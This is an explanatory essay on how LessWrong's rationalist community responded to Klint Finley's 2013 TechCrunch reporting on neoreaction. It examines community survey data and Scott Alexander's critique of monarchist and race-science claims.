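# How LessWrong rationalists responded to Klint Finley's reporting on neoreaction

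## What Finley wrote, and how neoreaction and LessWrong were connected

Neoreaction, also known to its followers as NRx or the Dark Enlightenment, is a blogging movement of the late 2000s and 2010s. Its followers reject democracy and equality and favour monarchy, or rule by a figure like a company's chief executive. It began with Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. On 22 November 2013 the technology news site TechCrunch published an article about the movement by the journalist Klint Finley, who mentioned LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, as one of the places where neoreactionaries turned up. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected strongly, and its members continued to argue about how the association arose.

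### What neoreactionaries believe

Moldbug's case against democracy starts from the quality of the voters. In *The Hanson-Moldbug debate*, Moldbug (2010) borrowed the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle's argument that if nine men in ten are fools, a vote among the ten won't produce wisdom unless something first cancels the fools' nine votes. A betting market partly does this, because foolish traders lose their money and leave, but an election has no such mechanism. Moldbug compared self-government to a chess game in which envious spectators shoot the player and choose the moves themselves. The remedy was to hire a chess player, which in politics meant bringing back the "aristocratic and/or monarchical" government of earlier centuries.

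The monarch Moldbug had in mind was more like a chief executive than a Bourbon king. In *Against political freedom* (2007), a post on Unqualified Reservations, he described a "neocameralist" state, a business with shareholders that owns a country. Its revenue comes from a single property tax, so the value of the business depends on the tax rate and the total value of the real estate. If a contract fixes the rate, the owners can only get richer by raising property prices, and any policy that made the country less pleasant to live in would cost them money. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson quotes the passage where Moldbug proposes tens or even hundreds of thousands of independent mini-countries, each run by its own joint-stock corporation "without regard to the residents' opinions". Residents have no vote, but those who dislike their government have the right to move to another country, an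 arrangement Moldbug called all "exit," no "voice".

Early critics questioned the incentives. An economics blogger writing on Econlib (2008) replied that corporations are efficient because competition eliminates the worst of them, not by nature, and that a corporation with the US government's monopoly powers would probably run no better than the government does. Moldbug's patchwork of tiny states partly answers this by supplying competition, but only as long as the rulers let people leave. In *My Moldbug Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Moldbug simply claimed to know that rulers would let people leave and would not cheat their investors. Carson objects that people without the capital to found a private state would be free only to choose which lord to live under.

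Neoreactionaries think democracy works badly, so they need to explain why nearly everyone approves of it. Their explanation is "the Cathedral", Moldbug's name for the universities, press and civil service, which he saw as one body that determines which opinions are acceptable. Michael Anissimov, another neoreactionary blogger, called it a "self-organizing consensus", meaning that nobody has to coordinate it. Moldbug regarded progressivism as a religion and thought these institutions punished heretics.

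Many of the heresies concern race. Neoreactionaries use the term "human biodiversity" for the belief that IQ is among the most important human traits, is mostly genetic, and differs between racial groups for genetic reasons. Finley pointed out that the older name for this is scientific racism. The belief also supports their political theory, because an inherited difference in ability offers a justification for aristocracy once nobody believes in the divine right of kings. *Silicon Valley's Dark Enlightenment?* (2018), by the anti-racism group Hope not Hate, quotes the writer Park MacDougald's judgement that even the neoreactionaries who are not white supremacists lean towards a hereditarian determinism that "bleeds easily into outright racism".

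### LessWrong and the people around it

Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 to discuss how people reason badly and how they might reason better. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that works on preventing smarter-than-human AI from causing disaster. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, was one of LessWrong's most popular authors before he started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. People in this circle call themselves rationalists, a label unrelated to the philosophical school of rationalism.

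### Finley's article

*Geeks for Monarchy* (Finley, 2013) mentions LessWrong once, in the third paragraph. Finley wrote that readers might already have come across neoreactionaries on "tech hangouts" such as LessWrong and Hacker News (a discussion site for programmers and startup founders), where they traded obscure remarks about Moldbug and the Cathedral. This modest claim was true. Reactionaries had posted on LessWrong for years, although some of the more prominent ones had stopped by the end of 2012. Finley gave no numbers and did not claim that other users agreed with them. The article does not name Yudkowsky or use the word "rationalist".

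MIRI also comes up once, much further down, in a paragraph about the investor Peter Thiel. Finley noted that Thiel's fund had invested in a company belonging to Balaji Srinivasan, who had recently given a speech on "exit"; that the co-founder of Yarvin's startup had received a Thiel Fellowship; and that Anissimov "was the media director" of the "Thiel-backed Machine Intelligence Institute" (the name is missing the word "Research"). Finley did not mention MIRI's connection to LessWrong, so only a reader already familiar with the community could have connected the two references.

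Finley wrote that the links were enough to "make a conspiracy theorist's head spin", but was "not actually suggesting that there's a conspiracy" and did not necessarily think Thiel was a neoreactionary. Finley called pure neoreaction "an extreme minority position" that would probably never get beyond "a tiny cult following".

Finley's explicit claims are fairly cautious, but the article's suggestions go further. Finley denied a conspiracy but wrote that readers could see "a certain set of ideas" spreading through the startup scene. The evidence was largely the list of people with Thiel's money in common, which was meant to show influence but mostly shows that one rich investor backed a lot of things. Finley also reported an "explosion of interest" since late 2012, without giving figures, and offered a theory of why neoreaction appeals to "white male geeks", which is that it lets them see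 themselves as both natural rulers and victims of a secret religious order. That may well be right about some of them, but Finley gave no evidence for it beyond its plausibility, and it is the part of the article most likely to affect how a reader thinks of any forum mentioned earlier.

In this light, it is odd that Finley never told readers that Alexander came out of LessWrong. Finley relied on Alexander more than on any other critic, and quoted a passage from the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, Alexander's long rebuttal of the movement, on how miraculous the stability of modern Britain would have looked to Elizabeth I. Four of the ten links that Finley listed under "Against Neoreaction" go to pieces by Alexander. Yet the article presented the forum only as a place where neoreactionaries gathered, and the movement's most thorough opponent as a blogger with no stated connection to LessWrong. If LessWrong's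 members had a fair grievance against the article, it was probably this omission more than the sentence that mentioned them.

Finley ends the article with a plea against "public shamings and firings", saying that neoreactionaries should change "their minds, not their jobs". Finley had guessed that Srinivasan would find neoreactionary views repulsive, but Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) highlighted a New York Times report that Srinivasan had privately proposed in 2013 using the Dark Enlightenment's followers to harass journalists. In *Ready For Prime Time?*, Malcolm Pollack, a blogger sympathetic to neoreaction, endorsed a complaint that Finley had taken too narrow a view of the community.

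### Connections before the article

Finley left out the oldest link between neoreaction and LessWrong. Before founding LessWrong in 2009, Yudkowsky wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, then a group blog, where Hanson was the other main contributor. Moldbug commented there in 2007 and 2008 under the name "Mencius". Many of the blog's readers followed Yudkowsky to LessWrong, and some had already read Moldbug.

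Hanson, unlike most academics, took Moldbug seriously enough to argue with him. They disagreed about futarchy, Hanson's proposal that governments use betting markets to choose policies. Traders would bet on how well the country would do with and without a policy, and the government would adopt it if traders expected better results with it. Moldbug wrote a 7,400-word attack on the proposal. In *Reply to Moldbug* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the attack "confused and rambling" but answered it point by point because Moldbug seemed to have "passion and potential". The two debated in public in January 2010.

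Moldbug's main argument there was about bribery. If a trader would gain X dollars from a government decision, and would have to lose Y dollars on bets to push the market into recommending it, manipulation is profitable whenever X is greater than Y. Hanson had a theoretical model, laboratory experiments and cases from real markets in which manipulation failed. Moldbug answered that these were only examples in which Y happened to be larger, and that nobody could prove it always would be. Hanson suggested starting with markets on whether a company should fire its chief executive, and extending them if they built up a good record. According to Hanson, Moldbug would not accept even a good record as evidence, yet believed, without any data from the past century, that the best governments are single rulers with "iron fists and complete discretion". Hanson ends his post by asking what more one can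 say to such a person.

The contact was real and gave Moldbug an audience among people who went on to read LessWrong, but it is poor evidence of agreement. It was also Hanson who debated him, on a blog that Yudkowsky had by then left for LessWrong.

Anissimov is a closer connection, since he had been media director at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. He and several others then set up More Right, a neoreactionary blog whose name is a pun on LessWrong, and some reactionaries who had grown tired of LessWrong went to write there. Finley's reading list links to it three times, including to a post about Alexander's response to Anissimov's claims, so the two camps were clearly reading each other in 2013. Anissimov's politics are little evidence of what MIRI's researchers thought, but they show that someone could work in this circle and become one of neoreaction's main spokesmen.

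In April 2013 Scharlach, a neoreactionary who blogged at Habitable Worlds, drew a map of the sites that made up the Dark Enlightenment and included LessWrong. (Scharlach also made the complaint about Finley's narrowness that Pollack endorsed.) The wiki article *Neoreactionary movement* notes that many of those on the map would not have thought they belonged there. Alexander mentioned the map in Slate Star Codex's *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map* as one of the models for a similar chart of the rationalist community.

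A site can be important to a small movement even if few of the site's readers belong to it, so it is easy to read too much into the diagram. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander put the whole movement at "a few hundred very online people". If, for illustration, there were 300 neoreactionaries and half of them read a forum with 10,000 readers, Scharlach would have been right to draw the forum as a landmark, even though neoreactionaries made up only 1.5% of its readership.

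Hope not Hate thinks the overlap between neoreaction and the technology world comes mostly from the libertarianism that was already there. That fits Finley's description of many neoreactionaries as libertarians who had given up on democracy, and LessWrong also had many libertarians. On this account, many people might have read both because both appealed to the same sort of person, without anyone at LessWrong having to recruit them.

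### Order of events

- **2007:** Moldbug starts Unqualified Reservations and is soon commenting on Overcoming Bias.
- **2009:** Yudkowsky founds LessWrong.
- **January 2010:** Moldbug and Hanson debate futarchy.
- **July 2010:** The libertarian blogger Arnold Kling applies the word "neo-reactionary" to the movement, and the name sticks.
- **April 2013:** Scharlach publishes the map.
- **20 October 2013:** Alexander publishes the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*.
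- **22 November 2013:** TechCrunch publishes Finley's article, which quotes the FAQ.

Alexander's rebuttal thus came out 33 days before the article and cannot have been a reply to it.

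## Yudkowsky's denial, and what the surveys show

Yudkowsky answered Finley mainly in a note on another LessWrong user's post. In late 2012 the user had seen several people recommend Moldbug's writing and asked why he was so popular there. Yudkowsky later added a correction under the question, and the post's title now ends with a bracketed answer that Moldbug isn't popular there. Yudkowsky wrote that 2.5% of respondents to the 2012 LessWrong survey (30 of 1,195) had identified as "reactionary" or "Moldbuggian". If that was higher than the share in the general population, he thought the readers Moldbug had brought from Overcoming Bias were enough to explain it. He could not remember anyone else talking about Moldbug on LessWrong "in the last year or so". He wanted a correction because the post had reached the first page of Google's results for Moldbug, and because "sloppy / agenda-promoting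 journalists such as Klint Finley" had, in his view, pretended that Moldbug was popular on LessWrong and Hacker News for "speaking out for angry entitled Silicon Valley elites".

The note has no date. It mentions Finley, so Yudkowsky presumably wrote it after 22 November 2013. He relied on the 2012 survey, which suggests that he wrote it before the 2013 results came out in January 2014, but he could have used the older figures after that.

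Finley had claimed only that neoreactionaries cropped up on LessWrong, not that Moldbug was popular there. In his next sentence, which appears in *Rise of the neo reactionaries*, a forum thread that reposts the article's opening, he conceded that they "aren't exactly rampant in the tech industry". The part about Silicon Valley elites is closer to what Finley wrote. In the same sentence, he wrote that Peter Thiel had voiced similar ideas and that Pax Dickinson, a former chief technology officer of Business Insider, said neoreactionary thought had influenced him. Yudkowsky was therefore rebutting a stronger claim than Finley had made, although a hurried reader could have believed it after reading the article.

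There is little doubt that Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction. When a user asked for his view of Moldbug in the 2012 thread, a year before the article, he replied that politics had "mindkilled" Moldbug (LessWrong slang for losing one's judgement over politics) and that "he cannot separate the normative and the descriptive", meaning what ought to be and what is. Yudkowsky disavowed the movement again on Tumblr on 8 April 2016. Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book about neoreaction and is one of LessWrong's harsher critics, accepts that he repudiates it.

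Moldbug didn't regard LessWrong as an ally either. In his response to the TechCrunch article, he called Alexander a disciple of an "equally humorless" movement and compared LessWrong to Robespierre's Cult of Reason. When a member posted this on LessWrong, another pointed out that the site's main recruiting material was Harry Potter fan fiction. One user thought Moldbug was "somewhat on target", because LessWrong had no reliable way of teaching people wisdom, but another replied that Moldbug could hardly have been further off.

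### How well the note holds up

The figure of 30 is right, but Yudkowsky described it wrongly. *2012 Survey Results* shows that Alexander asked about politics in three separate questions. Thirty people chose "reactionary" on one, and 19 called themselves "Moldbuggian" on another. Most of the 19 were probably also among the 30. If none were, the total would be 49, or 4.1% of the sample. Many respondents skipped the question that offered "reactionary", and the 30 were 3.2% of the 939 who answered it. None of these figures would make Moldbug popular. For comparison, 29 people called themselves futarchists, after Hanson's proposal.

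The explanation from Overcoming Bias is plausible, but Yudkowsky's only evidence for it was that Moldbug had commented there. In the 2012 survey, 265 respondents (22.4%) had been around since Overcoming Bias. If Moldbug's old readers account for the reactionaries, most of the 30 should be among those 265, and could make up as much as 11% of them. Alexander published the data, so somebody could check this. The 2013 survey gives the explanation a little indirect support, because neoreactionary blogs do not seem to have sent LessWrong many readers directly. Alexander listed every site that had referred more than one respondent to LessWrong, and neither Unqualified Reservations nor More Right was among them, though three people had come from Accelerating Future, Anissimov's older blog about technology.

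Yudkowsky's claim about recent discussion is the weakest of the three. He presented it as his recollection, and he may well have missed the discussions that took place. But after the activist Aaron Swartz died in January 2013, a LessWrong user posted a summary of Moldbug's essay on the affair and praised its theme as one of Moldbug's "real contributions" to political blogging. A commenter on the 2012 post also mentioned a discussion of Moldbug from the previous month. These isolated cases don't show that Moldbug was a regular topic, but they do show that Yudkowsky's "at all" was too strong.

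### The figures from 2012 to 2023

*2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 people, who had to choose between libertarian, conservative, liberal, socialist and communist, so it doesn't show how many identified as reactionary. The organisers offered more options from 2012, and the table gives the results from six surveys.

| Year | Label | Type of question | People choosing it | Share of all respondents | Share of those answering |
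|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Reactionary | Second politics question, short list | 30 of 1,195 | 2.5% | 3.2% of 939 |
| 2013 | Reactionary | Long list with write-in | 40 of 1,636 | 2.4% | 3.3% of about 1,207 |
| 2014 | Neoreactionary | Long list with write-in | 29 of 1,503 | 1.9% | Not given |
| 2016 | Neoreactionary | Long list with write-in | 28 of 3,060 | 0.92% | Not given |
| 2022 | Reactionary | Single list with write-in | 3 of 186 | 1.6% | 1.8% of about 165 |
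| 2023 | Reactionary | Single list, no write-in | 6 of 558 | 1.1% | 1.2% of 493 |

Two smaller surveys, with about 300 responses in 2017 and 61 in 2020, would be of little use for measuring a group this small. The 2022 survey has the same problem, since one person ticking the box as a joke would have added 0.6 percentage points. Respondents do sometimes joke on these surveys, as in 2012, when one said he favoured fascism, but only if he could be the leader.

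Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because the 95% ranges for 2012 and 2016 don't overlap. For the larger surveys, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* the number of respondents. For 2012 this is 1.96 × √(0.0251 × 0.9749/1,195), or about 0.9 points, which gives a range of 1.6% to 3.4%. For 2016 the margin is about 0.3 points, which gives a range of 0.6% to 1.3%.

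Much of the fall might come from who took the survey and how many of them skipped the question. The number of self-described reactionaries hardly changed between 2012 and 2016 (30 and 28), while the number of respondents rose by more than 150%. The organisers aimed the 2016 survey at the "diaspora", meaning people who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs and groups, so it reached a wider population. Its percentages are also based on all respondents, including those who skipped the question. *2016 LessWrong diaspora survey analysis part four politics (2016)* reports that only 1,692 people, about 55% of the sample, gave their level of interest in politics. If a similar number answered the question about affiliation, the 28 neoreactionaries were about 1.7% of them. That is still lower than the comparable 3.2% for 2012, but the fall is much smaller.

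### What could be wrong with the percentages

The margins above assume a random sample of LessWrong's users, which no survey of volunteers can provide. Alexander was sceptical of his own numbers in 2012. He knew people closely involved in the community who had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it, and he cited a count of 1,390 people who had written at least ten comments on the site. Only about 600 of his respondents had ever commented, so the survey missed most of the regular commenters, and their politics are unknown.

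Reactionaries may have been less willing than other users to state their views, even anonymously, or more eager to be counted. If they were half as likely as everyone else to take the 2012 survey, their true share would have been about 4.9%, and if they were twice as likely, about 1.3%. Only a much larger bias would make them a large part of the membership, so I'd treat "a few per cent" as fairly safe but wouldn't rely much on the decimal places.

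The wording of survey options can change the results. In *2014 Survey Results*, Alexander reported that he had renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" without changing its description, and about eight percentage points of respondents moved to it from "Liberal". He also changed "Reactionary" to "Neoreactionary" that year, and the share choosing it fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. Some reactionaries may have left, but the old label could also have attracted people who favored monarchy and an established church and had never read Moldbug.

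Alexander's 2022 survey of Astral Codex Ten readers demonstrates this better. He had previously used Singapore as the example of what "neoreactionary" meant. In 2022 he used a different example, and the share choosing the option fell by more than half. Many of the people who had ticked the box probably admired a rich, orderly and not very democratic city-state, and without that example did not think of themselves as part of Moldbug's movement. That is more likely than over half of his neoreactionary readers having changed their minds or left. A draft of that year's LessWrong survey used the old Singapore wording, but the organiser leaned towards a version without examples, and *2022 Survey Results* lists the option as "Reactionary". The organiser also mistakenly let people write in their own answers, which may have drawn some away from the listed labels. Small changes between years therefore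 mean very little.

The earliest survey figure may also come from after the peak, because some prominent reactionaries had left LessWrong around the time Alexander first offered the label, in late 2012. One sympathiser later wrote that they had left because the site was a bad place to discuss anything politically incorrect. Earlier surveys didn't include the label, so they can't be used to work out the share of reactionaries in 2010 or 2011.

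### The critics' case

Sandifer argues that LessWrong had a vocal group of neoreactionaries, out of proportion to their numbers elsewhere, and that many more members took their ideas seriously without calling themselves neoreactionaries. This argument doesn't depend on neoreactionaries having been numerous. Jon Evans, a journalist and novelist who has written about the rationalists, asks why the site attracted neoreactionaries.

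The surveys support Sandifer's point about disproportion. More respondents chose "reactionary" than "conservative" in 2012 (30 against 24) and in 2013 (40 against 16), and neoreactionaries still outnumbered conservatives in 2014. In most democracies, ordinary conservatives are an enormous part of the public and neoreactionaries are barely detectable, but on LessWrong, someone on the right who wasn't a libertarian was more likely than not to be a reactionary. Alexander called the neoreactionaries "a bizarre local sect". If the whole movement had about 300 members, the 40 respondents of 2013 would have been about an eighth of it, assuming they all belonged. Yudkowsky's comparison with the size of LessWrong obscures this disproportion.

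Whether other members took the ideas seriously depends on the idea. The 2013 survey asked people to rate "human biodiversity", the movement's term for its views on race, from 1 (not at all favourable) to 5 (very favourable). The 1,305 answers averaged 2.7, slightly below the midpoint, but at least a quarter were a 4 or 5. That is more than 320 people, about eight times the number who called themselves reactionary. Some may have understood the phrase as a harmless statement about genetics, but people who rated it highly tended to rate feminism and immigration lower, which suggests that many recognised it as a political position.

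Reactionary ideas about government had much less support. In 2012, 476 respondents reported their scores on the Political Compass, an online test with one scale that runs from −10 (most libertarian) to +10 (most authoritarian). The average was −5, and about three-quarters scored −4 or lower. People with such scores are unlikely to support an absolute ruler, even one who has shareholders. The surveys support Sandifer's claim if it means that a sizeable minority was open to the movement's beliefs about race, but they show little sign of similar openness to its plans for the state.

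A handful of prolific people could easily dominate a political thread while making up a tiny share of survey respondents, so the survey doesn't settle how vocal the reactionaries were. Of the 2012 respondents, 622 had posted something and 545 never had. If all 30 reactionaries were among those who had posted, they made up 4.8% of that group. If each of them also wrote five times as many comments as the average person in the rest of the group, they produced about 20% of its comments. Both assumptions are invented, but very unequal participation was normal on LessWrong. The median respondent had 4.5 points of karma, the score users earn from other people's votes, while the mean was 1,078.

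Members' recollections in the 2012 thread are compatible with this. One member could think of only about two loud Moldbuggians, one of them already inactive. Another thought people mentioned Moldbug no more often than various other bloggers, and that references to him stood out because his ideas were so far from what most people believe. A third admitted mistaking "a small but noticeable minority" for a consensus. That description roughly matches what Sandifer alleges, though two people would be a very small faction.

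The comment archive could settle the question. A researcher would need to take all comments from, say, 2009 to 2014, find those that discuss Moldbug or defend neoreactionary positions, and calculate how many people wrote them and what fraction of political discussion they made up. Searching for his name would not be enough, since it would count hostile comments as support and miss reactionaries who never mentioned him. Readers who didn't know the commenters' politics would have to sort the comments by position. The votes would then show whether other members rewarded reactionary arguments or only tolerated them. Comparing the survey answers of high-karma users with those of everyone else would be quicker but cruder.

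Even a complete count would not answer Evans's question, and at least one member had already raised a version of it. A newcomer had first come across LessWrong on a map of neoreactionary websites and couldn't see why it was there. The member replied that the surveys showed LessWrong's members didn't generally endorse neoreaction, but that this was the second time they had heard the site called neoreactionary, and "once might be coincidence, but twice needs explanation". Yudkowsky's answer explains how some of Moldbug's readers came to LessWrong, but not why they liked it enough to stay.

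Users in the 2012 thread offered several guesses. One thought LessWrong liked "metacontrarians", people who enjoy rejecting the sophisticated opinion as well as the common one. Another joked that the site selected for readers attracted to anyone with a Big Philosophical System and several years of lengthy blog posts, which describes Yudkowsky as well as Moldbug. A third saw Moldbug's system as libertarianism taken a few steps further, and 30% of respondents that year were libertarians. These guesses all sound plausible to me, but most would also apply to other forums full of argumentative programmers. To find out whether LessWrong was unusual, someone would have had to ask users of a site like Hacker News the same political question.

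## Scott Alexander's case against neoreaction

In March 2013, Scott Alexander published "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell", a sympathetic summary of neoreactionary ideas. Seven months later, he published a rebuttal.

Rationalists call the first step "steelmanning", putting an opponent's case in its strongest form before answering it. In one passage, Alexander described Western society as having moved left for centuries, from the divine right of kings to the New Deal and the civil rights movement. He wrote that someone who urges society to move left faster gets a professorship for being a bold iconoclast, while someone who suggests going back gets fired. One blogger thought the summary passed the "ideological Turing test", meaning a reader could have mistaken its author for a believer. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes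 it as one of the better sympathetic summaries of the movement.

Alexander came to worry that he had presented the reactionary case too well. He had picked the arguments he found strong, which weren't always the ones reactionaries believed or cared about most. He therefore wrote *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* to argue against positions that reactionaries had actually defended, including some he thought were "really dumb". He published the 34,514-word FAQ on 20 October 2013, after about a month's work. His main targets were two bloggers, Moldbug for the idea of running a country as a company and Michael Anissimov of More Right for traditional monarchy. Anissimov was a useful target because he stated his theories plainly and gave evidence for them, but other reactionaries later complained that he did not speak for them.

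### Whether everything is getting worse

Anissimov had written that modern society was in "severe decline", citing crime, suicide, debt, impatience, civic participation and happiness. In the first part of *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, Alexander checked each of these claims and Anissimov's view that wars were becoming more frequent. Reactionaries blame a progressive movement that has been advancing across the West since at least the French Revolution, so Alexander wanted evidence of long declines in several countries rather than a bad decade in one.

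Alexander concluded that none of the seven trends was getting worse. The US suicide rate fell by about 20% between 1960 and 2002, and the British rate peaked in 1905. Happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long-term data. Anissimov's source for growing impatience compared countries and had almost nothing about change over time. Alexander did accept that traditional rural societies had less suicide and divorce.

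Crime is the hardest of these to settle. Moldbug had quoted a Victorian writer who claimed a man could walk anywhere in London without a thought of danger. Alexander replied that Londoners had panicked about street robbery in 1856 and 1862, and that 89% of American men now tell pollsters they feel safe walking alone at night. He then compared murder rates, because police hear about most murders and the definition changes little. The Victorian rate was 1 to 2 per 100,000 people, and the modern British rate was 1.2, which he called "rather lower than the Victorian average".

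That is true of the average, but the history he quoted shows the rate falling to about 1 by the end of the 1880s and lower still after 1900. Modern Britain therefore had a slightly higher murder rate than late Victorian Britain, the period reactionaries admire. Better medicine makes the comparison worse for Alexander. A commenter on the blog Isegoria, under a post also titled *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), cited research estimating that American murder rates would be up to five times higher without four decades of medical advances. If, for illustration, modern medicine saves only half of the British victims who would once have died, today's rate of 1.2 corresponds to 2.4 in Victorian conditions, higher than in any year from 1857 to 1890 in Alexander's source. Alexander anticipated this objection by pointing out that serious assaults in America had more than halved in twenty years, but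 those figures don't cover the Victorian period.

The neoreactionary blogger Foseti had a broader complaint, which the Isegoria post quotes. He said he had never read a reactionary who thought everything was getting worse. They believed that improvements in technology had masked "massive declines in virtually all other aspects of society". This is close to what Anissimov wrote, and suicide and happiness are hardly measures of technology. Another commenter, T. Greer, asked what evidence could count against Foseti's version, since a reactionary could credit any improvement to technology. Someone replied that reactionary thought isn't a scientific thesis and doesn't need to be falsifiable. That protects the theory from Alexander's graphs, but it also prevents reactionaries from using graphs to support it.

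On 24 October, four days after publishing, Alexander accepted that he had relied too much on trends over about fifty years, when many reactionaries were comparing the present with preindustrial villages. He still thought the recent trends mattered, because plenty of reactionaries said life was better fifty years ago, and because an improving society has less reason to risk a complete redesign.

### Whether monarchies are more stable

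The reactionary argument for kings depends on the king being secure. An elected leader has to pander to voters and a dictator has to crush rivals, but a king whom nobody can remove is free to think about the country. Even a selfish king would take a modest share of the taxes and otherwise try to make his subjects rich. Moldbug's example was Elizabeth I. He wrote that her enemies could end her legitimacy only by killing her, so she did not need to terrorise her subjects into supporting her.

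Alexander's first objection was that monarchy makes security more important to a ruler without making the ruler any more secure. He argued that a president who loses power retires to a country house, but a queen's rivals will try to kill her if that is the only way to remove her.

Alexander then went through Elizabeth's family. Her grandfather, Henry VII, took the throne in a civil war and survived several rebellions, including the Cornish one of 1497. Her half-brother, Edward VI, faced the Prayer Book Rebellion and Kett's Rebellion, and left the crown to Lady Jane Grey. Elizabeth's half-sister Mary raised an army, seized the throne and eventually had Jane executed. Thomas Wyatt raised another army to replace Mary with Elizabeth, and Mary sent Elizabeth to the Tower of London. Mary, Queen of Scots, later made a bid for the crown. Alexander counted six rebellions in the family before Elizabeth's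 reign.

Alexander contrasted this with the later record of Britain, which by his count had gone three hundred years without a civil war unconnected with its colonies. Finley quoted this passage. Alexander also treated American presidents as a dynasty, the "Line of Washington", which had gone through 43 successions without a violent dispute. He argued that an election is a clear procedure for deciding who rules, which a country can repeat indefinitely. It also lets would-be rebels organise a campaign instead of an army, and produces governments with enough popular support to make a popular revolt pointless.

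The British figure is too high. Supporters of the exiled Stuart kings rose in 1715 and again in 1745, so by 2013 the run of peaceful successions was about 267 years. Both risings were over which family should hold the crown, so they count against hereditary monarchy. But Britain was barely democratic for much of the period. Few men could vote before 1832, and women did not get the vote on equal terms until 1928. The British record is therefore better evidence for a parliament that limits the king than for democracy. Alexander classed the American Civil War separately, as regional secession, even though it followed a disputed succession of sorts, the election of Abraham Lincoln. America's run of peaceful successions has also ended since he wrote, with the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, although the new president took office on schedule.

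Britain and the United States are two of the most successful democracies in history, and many young democracies have collapsed. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Alexander's: countries with well-established elections change rulers far more safely than the monarchies reactionaries admire. This still damages the reactionary theory, which depends on kings being unusually secure when the Tudors plainly were not.

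Anissimov preferred the example of Habsburg Austria and quoted the writer Stefan Zweig on how safe life there had felt. Alexander answered with Austria's history after 1800: two conquests by Napoleon, 11 simultaneous revolutions in 1848, repeated changes of constitution, and dissolution after a world war that Austria had started. The conquests are weak evidence against monarchy, since Napoleon overthrew republics too, but the revolutions came from within. Anissimov wrote a separate reply about Austria.

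### Freedom, massacres and North Korea

Reactionaries also claim that secure monarchs allow more freedom and kill fewer people. Moldbug's example was Elizabeth, who did not censor newspapers, but Alexander pointed out that this was because England had banned them, and smugglers brought in English news from Amsterdam. Anissimov compared killings under kings with killings under "demotist" rulers, Moldbug's term for any government that claims to rule in the people's name, which groups Stalin and Hitler with the leaders of liberal democracies. Alexander compared this to inventing the word "eargreyish" for grey animals with large ears, and then using the size of elephants to prove that mice are bigger than bears.

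Alexander also cited kings who killed on an enormous scale. The French crown's crusade against the Albigensian heretics may have killed a million people when France had about twelve million. Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as his personal property, and between two and fifteen million people died. The Congo is especially awkward for Moldbug because a single owner with overwhelming force was managing it for profit. Leopold's rule ended when Belgians forced him to hand the colony to their elected legislature.

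Alexander's most provocative example was Korea, which he called a perfect controlled experiment. The North has had three generations of hereditary absolute rule, the South became a democracy under American influence, and he said everybody knows which they would rather live in. An obvious objection is that communists founded North Korea and gave it a communist economy, so it is a poor test of monarchy. It also claims to rule for the people, which makes it demotist on Moldbug's definition. By grouping it with the Habsburgs, Alexander came close to the trick he had just objected to. Still, the example shows that a ruling family can treat a country as a family business and ruin it, which Moldbug had said no European king ever did.

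### Progress and the Cathedral

The third part concerns why societies have moved left. Moldbug traced progressivism to Calvinism in some places and to the Quakers in others. Alexander replied that long before either existed, ancient Rome had mass strikes for the rights of the poor, a welfare system and emperors from several ethnic groups.

Alexander tested the theory of the Cathedral on gay rights. Anissimov had called the New York Times the Cathedral's official mouthpiece, but in the 1960s the paper was running alarmed news reports about the growth of homosexuality in the city, and it changed its position only after activists had won over many other people. Alexander also collected polling on 34 political issues. Opinion had moved left on 19 and right on 13. Without the issues involving women and minorities, it had moved left on 11 and right on 12. An institution that controlled opinion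 should have done better on gun control and welfare, where the public had moved right.

Alexander's own explanation was that people become more liberal as they become richer, safer and more urban. The World Values Survey, which has polled people in about eighty countries, shows that these traits are correlated but doesn't establish which causes which. Alexander admitted that his more detailed explanations were "just-so stories".

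The reactionary blogger Free Northerner had calculated that America had adopted 70% of the Communist Party's 1928 platform. Alexander scored the 1920 Republican platform the same way and got 81%, or 23.5 of the 29 demands he could judge. He thought a fair test would need a scorer who didn't know which party had made each demand, but his result makes the 70% figure look meaningless.

Moldbug had found it suspicious that Harvard and Yale had the same politics without anyone enforcing it. In his response of 24 October, Alexander added that two large samples from the same population will always look alike, whether in their politics or in their preference for wine over beer. If 80% of academics are liberal and two universities each hire 2,000 of them at random, the standard deviation of the liberal share at each university is √(0.8 × 0.2/2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Sampling from the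 same population is enough to explain the similarity, though it doesn't explain why so many academics are liberal.

### The country as a company

Moldbug's design depends on shareholders voting for profit. Alexander gave Moldbug credit for originality but argued that shareholders would not reliably do this, whether ownership was widespread or concentrated. If every citizen had one share, a policy worth $10 billion a year would be worth about $30 to each American, and nobody would change their mind about abortion for $30. If the poor sold their shares, a small ruling class would end up owning the country. Alexander supposed that this class had ten thousand members, who would all be multibillionaires, and people that rich tend to care about things other than money.

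Alexander also doubted that a company would plan further ahead than a politician. The average chief executive lasted 6.8 years, less than a two-term president. He estimated that at a 10% discount rate, profits more than thirty years away account for 4% of a share's price. For a company with constant profits, the figure is 1/1.1³⁰, or about 5.7%, so his point holds even if his number was a little low.

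Moldbug proposed to prevent coups by putting cryptographic locks on every weapon, so that only troops loyal to the owners could fire. Alexander replied that if the weapons still worked after losing their connection, plotters would cut the connection and carry on, and if they didn't, a foreign army could cut it and disarm the whole country. Locks would not stop a guerrilla uprising either.

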